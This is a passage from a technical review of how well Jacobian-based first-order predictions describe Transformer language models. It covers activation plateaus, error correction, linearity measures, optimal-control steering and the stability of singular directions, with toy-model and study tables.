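| Oracle | 4.4% | 79.1% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

The adaptive method beat the tuned one by a statistically significant margin on every measure. On Wikipedia, it closed only about 9% of the gap between the tuned method's non-Chinese rate and the oracle's. On other web pages it closed 37%, presumably because a strength tuned on Wikipedia suits other text less well. The basins are therefore useful for choosing where a push should end, although the lowest point of a basin is often not the best place to stop.

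### What one Jacobian misses

The Jacobian at the starting activation would not have located the Chinese basin, because it gives the speed at only one point on the circle and the adaptive method needs the speed at many.

The 20-layer toy model puts numbers on the problem. The table compares the first-order prediction at x = 0 with the actual change in output:

| Step from the first state | Predicted change | Actual change |
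| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.00115 | 0.0012 |
| 0.4 | 0.0046 | 0.015 |
| 0.6 | 0.0069 | 0.985 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 1 |

A step of 0.6 crosses the boundary, and the actual change is over 140 times the prediction. For a step of 0.1, the prediction is accurate to within about 5%, so a researcher who tested only that step might reasonably conclude that the direction hardly matters.

In the middle of the boundary, the Jacobian instead overestimates the change. With a slope of 38, the predicted change for a step of 0.1 is 3.8, but the actual change is 0.485, because the output can change by only another 0.5. The output changes by 1 over the whole path, so the slope can stay at 38 for at most 1/38 of the path, or 2.6%.

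A large singular value can therefore mean that a direction has a large effect at any distance, or only that the activation is near a boundary. A small one can mean that the direction is irrelevant, or that the boundary is further away. Computing the Jacobian at several points along the intended step can distinguish these cases.

### Error correction or by-product?

The plateaus might be a by-product of components every Transformer has. The softmax at the output flattens confident predictions, attention softmaxes can saturate, and normalisation makes sensitivity vary along a straight path. For example, if A and B have equal length and are at right angles, RMSNorm's output changes twice as fast at the midpoint as at either end, even in an untrained model.

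None of these explains the measurements on its own. Janiak and colleagues found plateaus in the final residual stream vector, which comes before the output softmax. Their untrained models gave nearly straight curves, despite having the same softmax and normalisation operations as the trained ones. Shinkle and Heimersheim found plateaus even with attention frozen, so saturation learned in the attention layers can't be the whole explanation either. They also found almost identical curves in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm. That model began as an ordinary GPT-2, so its other layers may have taken over some of LayerNorm's role, and normalisation may still help sharpen boundaries in standard models.

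In the comments on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, Lawrence Chan offered a simpler explanation. A model that predicts well has to give similar outputs for similar texts, so its outputs should be stable around real activations, but it has no comparable constraint around artificial ones. Heimersheim agreed that this is a reason to expect plateaus but said it doesn't explain how the model produces them. He also reported that the difference between real and random disappeared when they perturbed the 12th layer instead of the 2nd, which suggests that the difference arises in the layers in between rather than in the final conversion to probabilities.

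The error-correction interpretation assumes superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features (such as "French" or "past tense") than they have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature adds a little noise to others. To compute reliably, a model would have to suppress small amounts of a feature and pass on large amounts. It would therefore suppress a random step, which spreads a little over many features, but pass on an equally long step along one feature.

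Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a consequence of this. They took pairs of directions, measured how far they could push along each before the output changed by a set amount, and repeated this for mixtures of the two. If a and b are the distances for the separate directions, they fitted the boundary for the mixtures with

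(x/a)ᵖ + (y/b)ᵖ = 1,

where x and y are the parts of the push along each direction. A response that depends on a quadratic form, such as vᵀJᵀJv, gives an ellipse, with p = 2. Such a form has at most as many perpendicular eigendirections as the space has dimensions, so it cannot single out a larger number of features. Error correction predicts p > 2, because a mixture contains less of each feature and so has to be longer to cross the boundary.

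They obtained candidate feature directions by subtracting the average activations for contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for these contrast directions, 2.16 for MELBO directions and 2.19 for sparse-autoencoder directions, compared with 1.97 to 2.02 for three kinds of control. Contrast directions also gave values above 2 in five other models. When the researchers gradually rotated them towards random directions, p fell towards 2.

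The boundaries depart from an ellipse consistently but only slightly. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only about 5% longer to reach the boundary than at p = 2, whereas fully independent thresholds would require it to be 41% longer. Imperfect candidate directions could hide a stronger effect. In a toy model with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true features and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. A quadratic form can therefore describe the shape of a boundary quite well in two dimensions, but this form comes from measured distances to the boundary, and JᵀJ at the starting point need not match those distances.

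*In Search of Natural Features*, a preliminary forum post from August 2026, looked for noise suppression in a single MLP of a small GPT-2 without LayerNorm. It scored each direction by how much more the MLP's Jacobian amplified it when the activation already contained a lot of it. A linear layer would give every direction a score of zero. Sparse-autoencoder directions scored higher than activations from real text, as error correction predicts, but they were not the maxima. A search for the highest scores repeatedly found the same four directions, including one for "the" and one for whitespace, so maximizing the score doesn't simply recover a long list of features.

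In five of seven model families, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found adjacent layers that systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream. This doesn't show that the layers do so to remove noise between features.

The evidence suggests that plateaus are learned, mainly in the MLPs, rather than a by-product of softmax and normalisation. There is weaker evidence that they come from error correction between individual features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus could also come from a general robustness acquired in training, or from layers that return activations to a curved surface where natural activations lie. Such layers would correct errors without having a fixed direction for each feature.

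## How far first-order predictions hold in practice

Plateaus show that a Jacobian can miss a large effect, but not how often this happens at the step sizes people use. To find out, one has to compare the first-order prediction with the actual change. Several results about "linear" Transformers don't make this comparison, because researchers use the word for three different properties:

- One linear map approximates a layer over a whole dataset.
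- A layer stays close to its tangent around one input. (The tangent is the layer's output at that input plus the first-order prediction.)
- A whole stack of layers stays close to its tangent around one input.

The 20-layer toy model of a plateau has the first two properties but lacks the third. On inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a straight line explains 99.8% of the variance in a single layer's output. One layer's tangent at x = 0 is also reasonable, predicting a change of 0.48 for a step of 0.6, when the actual change is 0.62. For all twenty layers, the tangent predicts a change of 0.007 for the same step, but the actual change is 0.985.

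### One linear map for a whole dataset

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured the first property in models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. They took the vectors that enter a layer as the rows of a matrix X and the vectors that leave it as the rows of Y. They subtracted the mean from each and scaled both matrices so that the squared entries add up to 1. The linearity score is then

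1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²,

where A ranges over all matrices and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. This is the share of the variance in the layer's output that the best linear map explains. (It is informative only with many more vectors than dimensions, since a linear map can fit a small set exactly.) The layers scored close to 1, and the paper's headline figure is 0.99.

Most of this linearity comes from the residual connection. A layer outputs x + F(x), and F(x) is usually much shorter than x. If F(x) were noise unrelated to x and a tenth as long, the identity map alone would explain 1/1.01, or 99%, of the variance, so a layer that only adds noise could also score 0.99. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted each layer's input from its output and scored the difference, linearity fell considerably, so they attribute the high scores partly to the small size of each layer's contribution.

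The score can also be high for a function that isn't smooth. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway along its range scores 0.75. And because the score pools the variance of all tokens, a good fit on most of them can hide a bad fit on a few. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, a small number of tokens had much larger errors than the rest. These errors matter for explanations, which usually concern a particular prompt.

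The score also changes with training, and it fell on average during pretraining. Fine-tuning on four tasks raised the score computed without the residual connection in all seven models tested, by between 0.004 and 0.38. Removing a few of the most linear layers, or replacing them with linear maps, did little harm to predictions, as expected if those layers change their input only slightly. None of these measurements uses a derivative, so they don't provide a linearisation radius.

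### Comparing Jacobians between inputs

If a layer were exactly linear, its Jacobian would be the same at every input. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, tested how close real layers come to this. They computed the Jacobian of each block of Gemma-2-2B at 50 inputs, varying only the residual stream vector at the last position. They then compared the Jacobians in pairs, using the m largest singular values of each (the matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂) and the matching left singular vectors (U₁ and U₂):

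similarity = ‖(U₁Σ₁)ᵀU₂Σ₂‖∗ / (‖Σ₁‖ ‖Σ₂‖).

Here ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is adapted from work on how singular vectors align across successive layers.

Jacobians for unrelated prompts had a similarity of up to about 0.8 in early and late layers, and less in the middle layers. For prompts about a single concept, the similarity in the middle layers was about 0.5. Qwen and Llama models gave similar patterns. Jacobians for code prompts were somewhat similar to those for Japanese or adversarial prompts, but more similar to each other.

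The score compares only output directions, not the Jacobian eigendirections, which are input directions. For example, the Jacobians uvᵀ and uwᵀ score a perfect 1 even if v and w are perpendicular, in which case the input direction that one responds to most strongly has no effect in the other. The results therefore show that a block's strongest responses tend to lie along similar output directions for different inputs, but not that the Jacobian at one input predicts the response at another.

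### Predicted and actual changes

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) tests the third property by comparing predicted changes with actual changes across all the remaining layers. The paper studies how models handle prompts damaged by deleting words, replacing them with function words such as "the", shuffling letters inside words, or inserting irrelevant sentences.

At a chosen layer, let h be the last position's vector for the clean prompt and h + e the same position's vector for the damaged prompt. Garg and Beck ran the clean prompt, replaced h with h + αe for α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and measured the change in the target token's logit, g. Since g is a single output, its Jacobian is the gradient ∇g, and the first-order prediction of the change is α∇g·e.

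At a quarter of the step (α = 0.25), predictions were close to the actual changes. At the full step (α = 1), accuracy depended on whether the model still answered the damaged prompt correctly. In pretrained models, the error at α = 0.25 was about twice as large for prompts the model answered incorrectly as for those it still answered correctly. At α = 1 it was about four times as large, rising to six to eight times by the final layers. The Jacobian was less accurate when the damage changed the answer, and explanations are often meant to account for such changes.

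Garg and Beck conclude that failed prompts lead through more strongly curved regions. They argue that a difference in step length alone would give the same error ratio at every α. This doesn't follow, because if the error were purely second-order, it would be proportional to α² in both groups, and the ratio would be constant however much the curvature differed. A growing ratio points to higher-order terms, which become significant at smaller α when steps are longer.

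Step length could explain much of the difference. Garg and Beck trained a 10-layer attention-only model on number sequences. At its last layer, the cosine similarity between the clean and damaged vectors was about 0.95 for repaired sequences and 0.40 for failed ones. The model normalises after every layer, so the vectors should have similar lengths, and the cosines then correspond to steps of about 0.3 and 1.1 times the activation's length. If the error grows with the square of the step length, it would be twelve times larger for the longer step, more than the six- to eightfold difference they report.

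There is some evidence that curvature also matters. Before fine-tuning, the small model still got half its answers right with 40% of the numbers corrupted. After fine-tuning on sequences with half their numbers zeroed, it could do so with 90% corrupted. Fine-tuning also reduced the linearisation error relative to the size of the displacement. Training can evidently make the response to corruption more linear, at least in this small model.

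Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, considers pushes at several places in the model at once. Let β be the vector of their strengths and G the matrix whose columns are the first-order effects of each push at strength 1, so that the predicted change is Gβ. If F(β) is the actual change, then

‖F(β) − Gβ‖ ≤ L E(β)/2,

where E(β) is the mean squared size of the push and L bounds the second derivative. This is the Taylor bound again: doubling every strength can quadruple the error.

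Zhang's main measurements compare the outcome with a target rather than with Gβ. In GPT-2 small, on a task of identifying which of two people a sentence refers to, a Jacobian-based method chose up to eight places to push. The pushes fell short of the requested change by about 20%, compared with 15% when real model runs were used to choose the places and 75% when the places were random. The 20% combines two errors, which can add up or partly cancel. The linear model may be unable to reach the target from the chosen places, and the real model may depart from the linear one.

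A second experiment gives clearer evidence of nonlinearity. Zhang paired each multiple-choice question with a copy in which the correct option and a wrong one were swapped. In Qwen3-4B, Zhang then pushed as many as eight attention heads from their state on the swapped copy towards their state on the original, at ten strengths from −1 to 2 times a fitted value. A linear response would rise or fall steadily. Only 25 of the 48 response curves had a rank correlation with strength of at least 0.95, which still allows a neighbouring pair to be out of order. In the other 23, a stronger push repeatedly had less effect than a weaker one.

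The table lists these measurements. Step sizes are in each study's own units, and the two given as fractions of activation length are the estimates from cosine similarity above.

| Study | Model | Layers crossed | Step | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM | One | None (whole dataset) | Variance explained by one linear map | About 0.99, considerably lower without the residual connection |
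| Skifstad and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | One | None (50 inputs compared) | Similarity of Jacobians' output directions | Up to about 0.8 in early and late layers, lower in the middle |
| Garg and Beck | 10-layer attention-only model | Chosen layer to logit | About 0.3 (repaired) and 1.1 (failed) of activation length at the last layer | Absolute error in logit | Up to 6–8 times larger for failed prompts |
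| Garg and Beck | Pretrained models up to 32B | Chosen layer to logit | 0.25 to 1 of the clean-to-damaged difference | Absolute error in logit | Failed-to-repaired ratio grows from about 2 to about 4 |
| Zhang | GPT-2 small | Up to 8 places to logits | Fitted multiple of the difference between paired prompts | Share of requested change left undone | 0.20 |
| Zhang | Qwen3-4B | Up to 8 heads to logits | −1 to 2 times the fitted push | Rank correlation of effect with strength | At least 0.95 in 25 of 48 curves |

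### Steering by optimal control, and how errors accumulate

Garg and Beck found larger first-order errors when they perturbed later layers, even though those changes had fewer layers to cross. But their experiment can't isolate the effect of depth, because their steps weren't the same size at every layer. The clean and damaged prompts end in the same token, so the early vectors at that position differ only by what attention has already brought in from the damaged part. That difference has more layers in which to build up before a late perturbation.

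Skifstad and colleagues derive a formula for accumulation as part of a steering method called A-LQR. The method adapts the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which control engineers use to keep a system such as an aircraft on course. At each moment, LQR applies a correction chosen to minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared corrections. A-LQR treats the layers of the Transformer as the moments in time.

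To reduce toxic output, for instance, they average the activations at layer k over harmless prompts and over toxic ones. The difference between the averages has a length μₖ and a unit direction vₖ. They compute each block's Jacobian Aₖ at the harmless average and use LQR to turn these Jacobians into matrices Kₖ. During generation, they add the correction

uₖ = (λμₖ − vₖ·zₖ) Kₖvₖ

to the current activation zₖ. The bracket measures how far the activation is from its target along vₖ, and λ sets the target's strength. They compute the Jacobians once and use them for every prompt and every token.

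For the distance δₖ between the activation and a reference path, their bound is

‖δₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖ ‖δ₁‖ + Σ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖ (‖εᵢ‖ + Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖²/2),

where the sum runs over the layers i before k. The term with Lᵢ is the linearisation error that layer i adds. The term εᵢ appears because a path of average activations isn't one the model would follow by itself. Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁ is the product of the matrices A − K for the layers in between, and it determines how much of an earlier error survives.

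Suppose every layer adds an error of the same size and multiplies the existing error by 0.8. The total error never exceeds five times what one layer adds. If the factor is 1.2, the total reaches 187 times that amount after twenty layers. A-LQR corrects the activation at every layer, which helps keep the factor low. When a Jacobian is used to explain a single push, no later layer is corrected, so the factor depends on A alone.

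In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the distance from the reference stayed within the bound at every layer. This is a weak test of linearity. Skifstad and colleagues estimated each Lᵢ from the largest error they saw in sampled runs of the same kind, so the bound was likely to hold however large the errors were.

The toy model suggests that how much the first-order error accumulates across layers depends on whether the step crosses a boundary. With a step of 0.4 from x = 0, which doesn't cross the boundary, the prediction is too small by a factor of 1.2 after one layer and 3.0 after ten, but only 3.2 after twenty. With a step of 0.6, which does cross it, the factor is 1.3 after one layer, 14 after ten and over 140 after twenty. This fits Shinkle and Heimersheim's finding that boundaries in GPT-2 Large sharpen with depth.

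### Random, natural and steering directions

Whether a prediction holds may also depend on the kind of direction. In Zhang's multiple-choice experiment, the 48 curves above used natural directions, each the difference between the two versions of the question being tested. Zhang also tried typical steering directions, which average these differences over other questions. With these, 47 of 48 curves either rose steadily or fell steadily, in about equal numbers.

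The averaged directions look far more linear, but they produced almost none of the requested change. On average, 101% to 103% of that change remained, where 100% means no progress, compared with 17% to 50% for the natural directions. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, and Zhang used the same fitted strengths for both kinds of direction. The averaged pushes were therefore probably smaller, and any smooth model responds more linearly to smaller pushes.

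For a step in a random direction, the error in a first-order prediction can be tiny in absolute terms and still exceed the predicted effect. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector has a component of only about 1/64 along the gradient, so a step in that direction has a predicted effect on a logit about 64 times smaller than that of an equally long step along the gradient.

Heimersheim and Mendel used random rotations and *Power Steering* used pushes along singular vectors, but the two studies differed in models, outputs and step lengths, so their results can't show whether first-order predictions hold better along random, natural or steering directions. A fair comparison would use the same layer and step length for each kind of direction, and report the error both in logits and as a fraction of the actual change.

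### Why steering can work when the prediction is wrong

A-LQR steers language models well. Skifstad and colleagues tested it on eight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It cut toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.18% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.1% to 0.12% in Llama-3-8B. These results don't by themselves show that the linear model behind the method is accurate.

The paper's own comparison with S-PID suggests otherwise. S-PID has the same targets but uses no Jacobians. It bases each correction on the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. On a set of highly toxic prompts, Llama-3-8B gave toxic continuations 39.7% of the time without steering. At λ = 1, S-PID reduced this to 2.7% and A-LQR to 13.2%. At λ = 2, S-PID reduced it to 0.3%, but only 4% of the words in its output were distinct, compared with 17% with A-LQR and 26% without steering.

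The Jacobians seem to help. They let A-LQR steer more strongly before the text becomes incoherent, and it scored 76.3 on a test of truthful and informative answers with Qwen-2.5-14B, compared with 61.5 for S-PID. But a Jacobian can improve the choice of direction without predicting the size of the effect, as Ayyub and Strand's results with steering vectors also suggested.

Feedback hides errors in the predicted size of an effect. In another of Zhang's experiments, a controller measured the average gap between the correct answer's logit and the wrong ones, then changed the strength of the push by 0.15 times the remaining error. If the response is linear, this procedure converges for any slope between 0 and about 13 logits per unit of strength, so the controller needs only the sign of the effect and a very rough idea of its size. With natural directions, the best method for choosing heads reached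 93 of 96 targets.

When Skifstad and colleagues applied A-LQR to adversarial prompts and to Japanese prompts with an English target, the linearisation error again increased and the bound became looser, but actual tracking remained stable.

Success at one strength doesn't show that the response is linear. One of Zhang's simpler methods picks the heads with the largest predicted contributions. On humanities questions, it came within 40% of the requested change in all eight repetitions, but only two of the eight curves rose steadily with strength.

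Researchers also usually tune the strength of a push based on its measured effect, which compensates for a wrong prediction. In the toy model, the slope at x = 0 implies that a change of 0.985 needs a step of about 85, but someone trying larger and larger steps would reach it at 0.6. Testing the linear model itself requires recording the first-order prediction for the push actually applied and comparing it with the measured change, before any later correction.

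## When Jacobian directions are stable enough to interpret

Steering a model only requires a direction that works. People who use a direction to explain a model usually claim more, for instance that the leading Jacobian eigendirection is the feature to which a prediction is most sensitive. That claim is doubtful if a slightly different input has a quite different leading direction. The leading direction can change this much even when the Jacobian is exact and the first-order prediction is accurate, because directions with nearly equal singular values are unstable.

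### How far a direction can turn

Suppose a small symmetric change E turns a symmetric matrix M, such as JᵀJ, into M + E. Let δ be the spectral gap, the distance from the eigenvalue of interest to its nearest neighbour. The Davis–Kahan theorem, which Chandler Davis and William Kahan published in 1970, limits the angle θ between the old eigenvector and the new one. In a convenient form,

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/δ,

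where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E. If 2‖E‖ is at least as large as δ, the bound allows any rotation.

Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of two 2 × 2 diagonal matrices rotates each matrix's eigenvectors by an angle θ, given exactly by tan 2θ = 0.02/δ, where δ is the difference between that matrix's diagonal entries.

| Original matrix | Gap | Largest rotation the bound allows | Actual rotation |
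| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| diag(1, 0.99) | 0.01 | Any | 31.7° |
| diag(1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2.3° | 1.1° |

In the first matrix, the eigenvalues change only slightly, from 1 and 0.99 to 1.006 and 0.984. If the matrix is JᵀJ, a step along the old leading direction still has 99.7% of the largest possible effect. The rotation therefore barely affects steering, but it undermines any interpretation of what the leading direction represents.

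Between nearby inputs, curvature supplies the change. If L bounds the second derivative, a step of length t changes J by at most Lt. When the top two singular values are close, the bound becomes roughly

sin θ ≤ 2Lt/(σ₁ − σ₂).

If σ₁ is 5% larger than σ₂, the guarantee is gone once J has changed by about 2.3% of σ₁.

### When only the subspace is stable

If we extend the first matrix to diag(1, 0.99, 0.5) and again add 0.01 to every off-diagonal entry, the leading eigenvector turns by about 32°, but the plane spanned by the first two eigenvectors tilts by only 1.6°, because their eigenvalues are far from the third. We can therefore say that the output is most sensitive to changes within this plane, but not that v₁ represents one thing and v₂ another, since a tiny change to the matrix replaces them with different axes for nearly the same plane.

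In *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the leading singular directions of image models. When training it to predict individual singular values, they left out directions whose singular values differ by less than 5%, because these can swap places from one image to the next. The other part of their training objective compares whole subspaces, which stay the same when directions within them swap.

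To be stable, a subspace also needs a gap between the last singular value it includes and the first it leaves out. A small gap also makes the subspace hard to compute. The usual method for large Jacobians repeatedly multiplies random vectors by JᵀJ. Each round multiplies the unwanted part by (σᵣ₊₁/σᵣ)² relative to the wanted part, where r is the number of directions kept. With a 5% difference at the cutoff, 61% of the unwanted part remains after five rounds. Bond and colleagues measured the alignment error after five rounds (0 for identical subspaces, 1 for perpendicular ones) and found 0.001 for a depth-estimation model, but 0.083 for DINOv2's image summary vector and 0.214 for CLIP's.

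The problem is worst among the smallest singular values, which rounding can make indistinguishable from zero. Any mixture of their directions then works equally well, so one can't interpret the directions individually. One can still interpret the subspace they span if a gap separates their singular values from the rest. An exact null direction can still be stable if it is the only one, as RMSNorm's radial direction is. RMSNorm's other singular values are all equal, so they have no preferred directions.

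### Eigenvectors of J are a different set of directions

If J is symmetric, its eigenvectors are also its singular vectors, and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Otherwise the two can disagree badly. Take

J = [0.9, 5; 0, 0.8],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, which seems to suggest that every disturbance shrinks. But the largest singular value is 5.1, so a step along (0.17, 0.98) grows fivefold. The eigenvector for 0.9 is (1, 0), which is 80° away from that direction. The two eigenvectors are only about 1° apart.

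Non-normality causes this. A normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, though they may be complex, and its singular values equal the sizes of its eigenvalues. Davis–Kahan limits how far the eigenvectors of JᵀJ can turn because JᵀJ is always symmetric, but it gives no such limit for the eigenvectors of a non-normal J. If we change the zero in the example to −0.01, both real eigenvalues become complex, 0.85 ± 0.22i. No real eigenvector is left, while the leading singular vector turns by about 0.02°.

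A complex pair of eigenvalues describes a plane in which repeatedly applying J makes vectors spiral. This is useful for studying how a disturbance would evolve if every layer were the same, but the singular vectors show which small step changes the output most.

### The choice of metric

Singular vectors also depend on how we measure the lengths of steps and output changes. Suppose J = diag(3, 1), so a unit step in x has three times the effect of a unit step in y. If activations typically vary by 0.1 in x and by 2 in y, a typical variation changes the output by 0.3 through x and by 2 through y. Measuring steps relative to typical variation therefore changes the top singular direction from x to y.

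In general, let a positive-definite matrix G define the squared length of an input step as vᵀGv, and let H do the same for outputs. The most sensitive directions then solve

JᵀHJv = λGv.

The usual singular vectors take both metrics, G and H, to be the identity. A different choice can open or close a spectral gap, so stability also depends on the metrics.

Euclidean length, the standard choice, can be the wrong measure for outputs. Adding 1 to every logit in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is a change of length about 224, but it leaves all the probabilities the same. Setting H to the softmax Jacobian at the predicted probabilities, diag(p) − ppᵀ, gives this shift a length of zero. For small logit changes, the squared length is then about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions.

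Bond and colleagues tested how much the output metric matters for a model that estimates a camera's position, orientation and field of view. Replacing the standard metric with one designed for rotations barely changed the ranking of image tokens by importance (rank correlation 0.995). This is reassuring for that model, but the model has only nine outputs, and the test did not compare individual directions.

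Eigenvectors of J depend less on the metric. A change of coordinates B, applied to both the input and the output, turns J into BJB⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues and the same eigenvectors written in the new coordinates. Rescaling only the output, entry by entry, changes them. Changing both sides together can still remove non-normality. In coordinates whose axes are the two eigenvectors, the example above becomes diag(0.9, 0.8), which is symmetric. Researchers who call a layer nearly symmetric mean that its Jacobian is nearly symmetric in the standard coordinates of the residual stream.

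### Measured spectra

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) made the most complete measurements of this kind in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They computed the full Jacobian of every layer, including the residual (or skip) connection, in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, at 1,000 Wikipedia samples. They averaged each layer's Jacobians and measured how far the 64 leading input directions overlap with the 64 leading output directions. This self-alignment is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions. They also multiplied the layers' Jacobians together and computed the effective rank of the product, which is the exponential of the entropy of its squared singular values scaled to sum to one. The effective rank is n if n singular values are equal and the rest are zero.

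| Model | Self-alignment, early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Effective rank, all layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 326 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 5.9 |

Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a progression from rotation in early layers to near-symmetry in late ones. "Rotation" can only mean that early layers send their most sensitive input directions to unrelated output directions. A pure rotation is a normal matrix, but their measure of non-normality, which is 0 for normal matrices and at most 1, is 0.91 in Llama's early layers. They also cite as evidence for rotation that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex. But a 4,096-dimensional matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers has about 51 real eigenvalues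 on average, so nearly 99% are complex.

The near-symmetry of late layers comes mostly from the skip connection's identity matrix. Without it, self-alignment in Llama stayed below about 0.2 in every layer. The layer's own share of J shrinks with depth. The size of J − I relative to J fell from 0.96 to 0.52, as expected from normalisation in a growing residual stream.

An identity matrix is the worst case for gaps between singular values, since they are all equal. Where the identity dominates the Jacobian, only a few outlying singular values are likely to have directions of their own. Fernando and Guitchounts report condition numbers (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) of around a million in Llama's early layers and 100 to 1,000 in the middle layers. The largest and smallest singular values are therefore far apart, but neighbouring ones may still be close.

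The low effective rank has the same limitation. Seven equal singular values, where no single direction is stable, give an effective rank of 7. So does a long series in which each value is about 18% smaller than the one before, where the leading directions may well be stable. There is some reason to expect wider gaps between singular values across many layers than in one. If two directions persisted through 32 layers and grew by 10% and 8% per layer, the first would end up with a singular value 80% larger than the second.

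Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end is too strong, because effective rank measures each direction's share of the total. If the largest singular value is 615, as in the Llama example of Islam and colleagues, a direction with a singular value of 6 has about a ten-thousandth of the top direction's squared effect, but a disturbance along it still grows sixfold.

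They also tested where the bottleneck comes from. The Schur decomposition separates the eigenvalues of a matrix from a triangular part that contains all its non-normality. Removing this part from every layer of Llama raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 45, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. Replacing it with random matrices of the same size raised the rank to 216. Removing or doubling the triangular part left the eigenvalues unchanged, so eigenvalues alone could not have shown how strongly the layers concentrate disturbances.

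All these numbers come from an artificial setting, because Fernando and Guitchounts passed each activation through its layer as if it were the only token in the text. Attention then gives that token a weight of 1 whatever its query and key are, so the query and key paths contribute nothing to the Jacobian. Averaging over the samples also hides how much the leading directions differ between inputs.

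Vo and Tong, in *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers*, measured the gap between the first two singular values as the ratio σ₂/σ₁ for the attention layers and MLPs of GPT-2 on sentences from Shakespeare. The ratio was consistently higher for attention. They take this to mean that attention concentrates its effect in fewer directions, but by their definition a higher ratio means a smaller relative gap. If their plots follow the definition, the leading direction is less stable for attention layers than for MLPs.

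### Do layers and tokens share directions?

If Jacobians at different tokens had the same singular vectors, those vectors would be much better candidates for interpretation. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, looked for this in more than 30 language models. They left out the skip connection and computed each block's Jacobian from one token to itself or to a later token. To compare two Jacobians J and J′, they took the K leading singular vectors of J′, as the columns of U′ and V′, and computed

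A = U′ᵀJV′.

If J has the same singular vectors, A is diagonal and contains J's singular values.

In trained models, A was close to diagonal between different blocks at the same token. It was also close to diagonal between different tokens when each Jacobian described a token's effect on itself. When the Jacobians described one token's effect on another, agreement varied between pairs. Untrained models did not show this pattern. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling grew throughout training and became strongest between neighbouring blocks. These results add to the comparison by Skifstad and colleagues, which covered only output directions, because a diagonal A also requires the input directions to agree.

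A diagonal A still doesn't show that individual singular vectors agree. Suppose both Jacobians have singular values 1 and 0.99, and the singular vectors of one are rotated by 32° relative to the other's on both the input and output sides. The off-diagonal entries of A are then only about 0.0045, because the singular values are nearly equal. Coupling is therefore evidence for shared subspaces, but it supports shared directions only where there are gaps between singular values. Aubry and colleagues found that the distribution of singular values varied considerably between models, so one can't assume such gaps.

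The coupling score is 1 − ‖A − S‖/Σsᵢ, where S is the diagonal matrix of J's K leading singular values sᵢ, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Across the language models, average coupling explained 80% of the variance in benchmark scores (R² = 0.8), more than parameter count, depth or embedding dimension did. In three small vision Transformers, coupling and accuracy at successive training checkpoints had an R² of 0.93, but two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

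The correlation is hard to interpret because the score depends on the singular value spectrum as well as on alignment. If two Jacobians are unrelated, A is close to zero and the score is about 1 − ‖S‖/Σsᵢ. This is 0.68 with ten equal singular values and close to 0 with one dominant singular value. A model with a flatter spectrum can therefore score higher without any more alignment, so the correlation may partly reflect the shape of the spectrum. The diagonal patterns in A are still good evidence that coupling exists.

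The coupling result and Fernando and Guitchounts's finding of near-chance alignment between adjacent layers can both be true, because they measure different things. Aubry and colleagues compared inputs with inputs and outputs with outputs, while Fernando and Guitchounts compared the output directions of one layer with the input directions of the next. If every layer read from the same direction and wrote to a second, perpendicular one, coupling would be perfect and the alignment between adjacent layers would be zero.

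The skip connection also matters because it adds the identity to a block's Jacobian. This doesn't change the Jacobian's eigenvectors, but it can change its singular vectors, so the leading directions of the block alone may differ from those of the full layer. Even if blocks agree when their skip connections are left out, a Jacobian across several complete layers may not have stable directions.

### Checks for a claim about one direction

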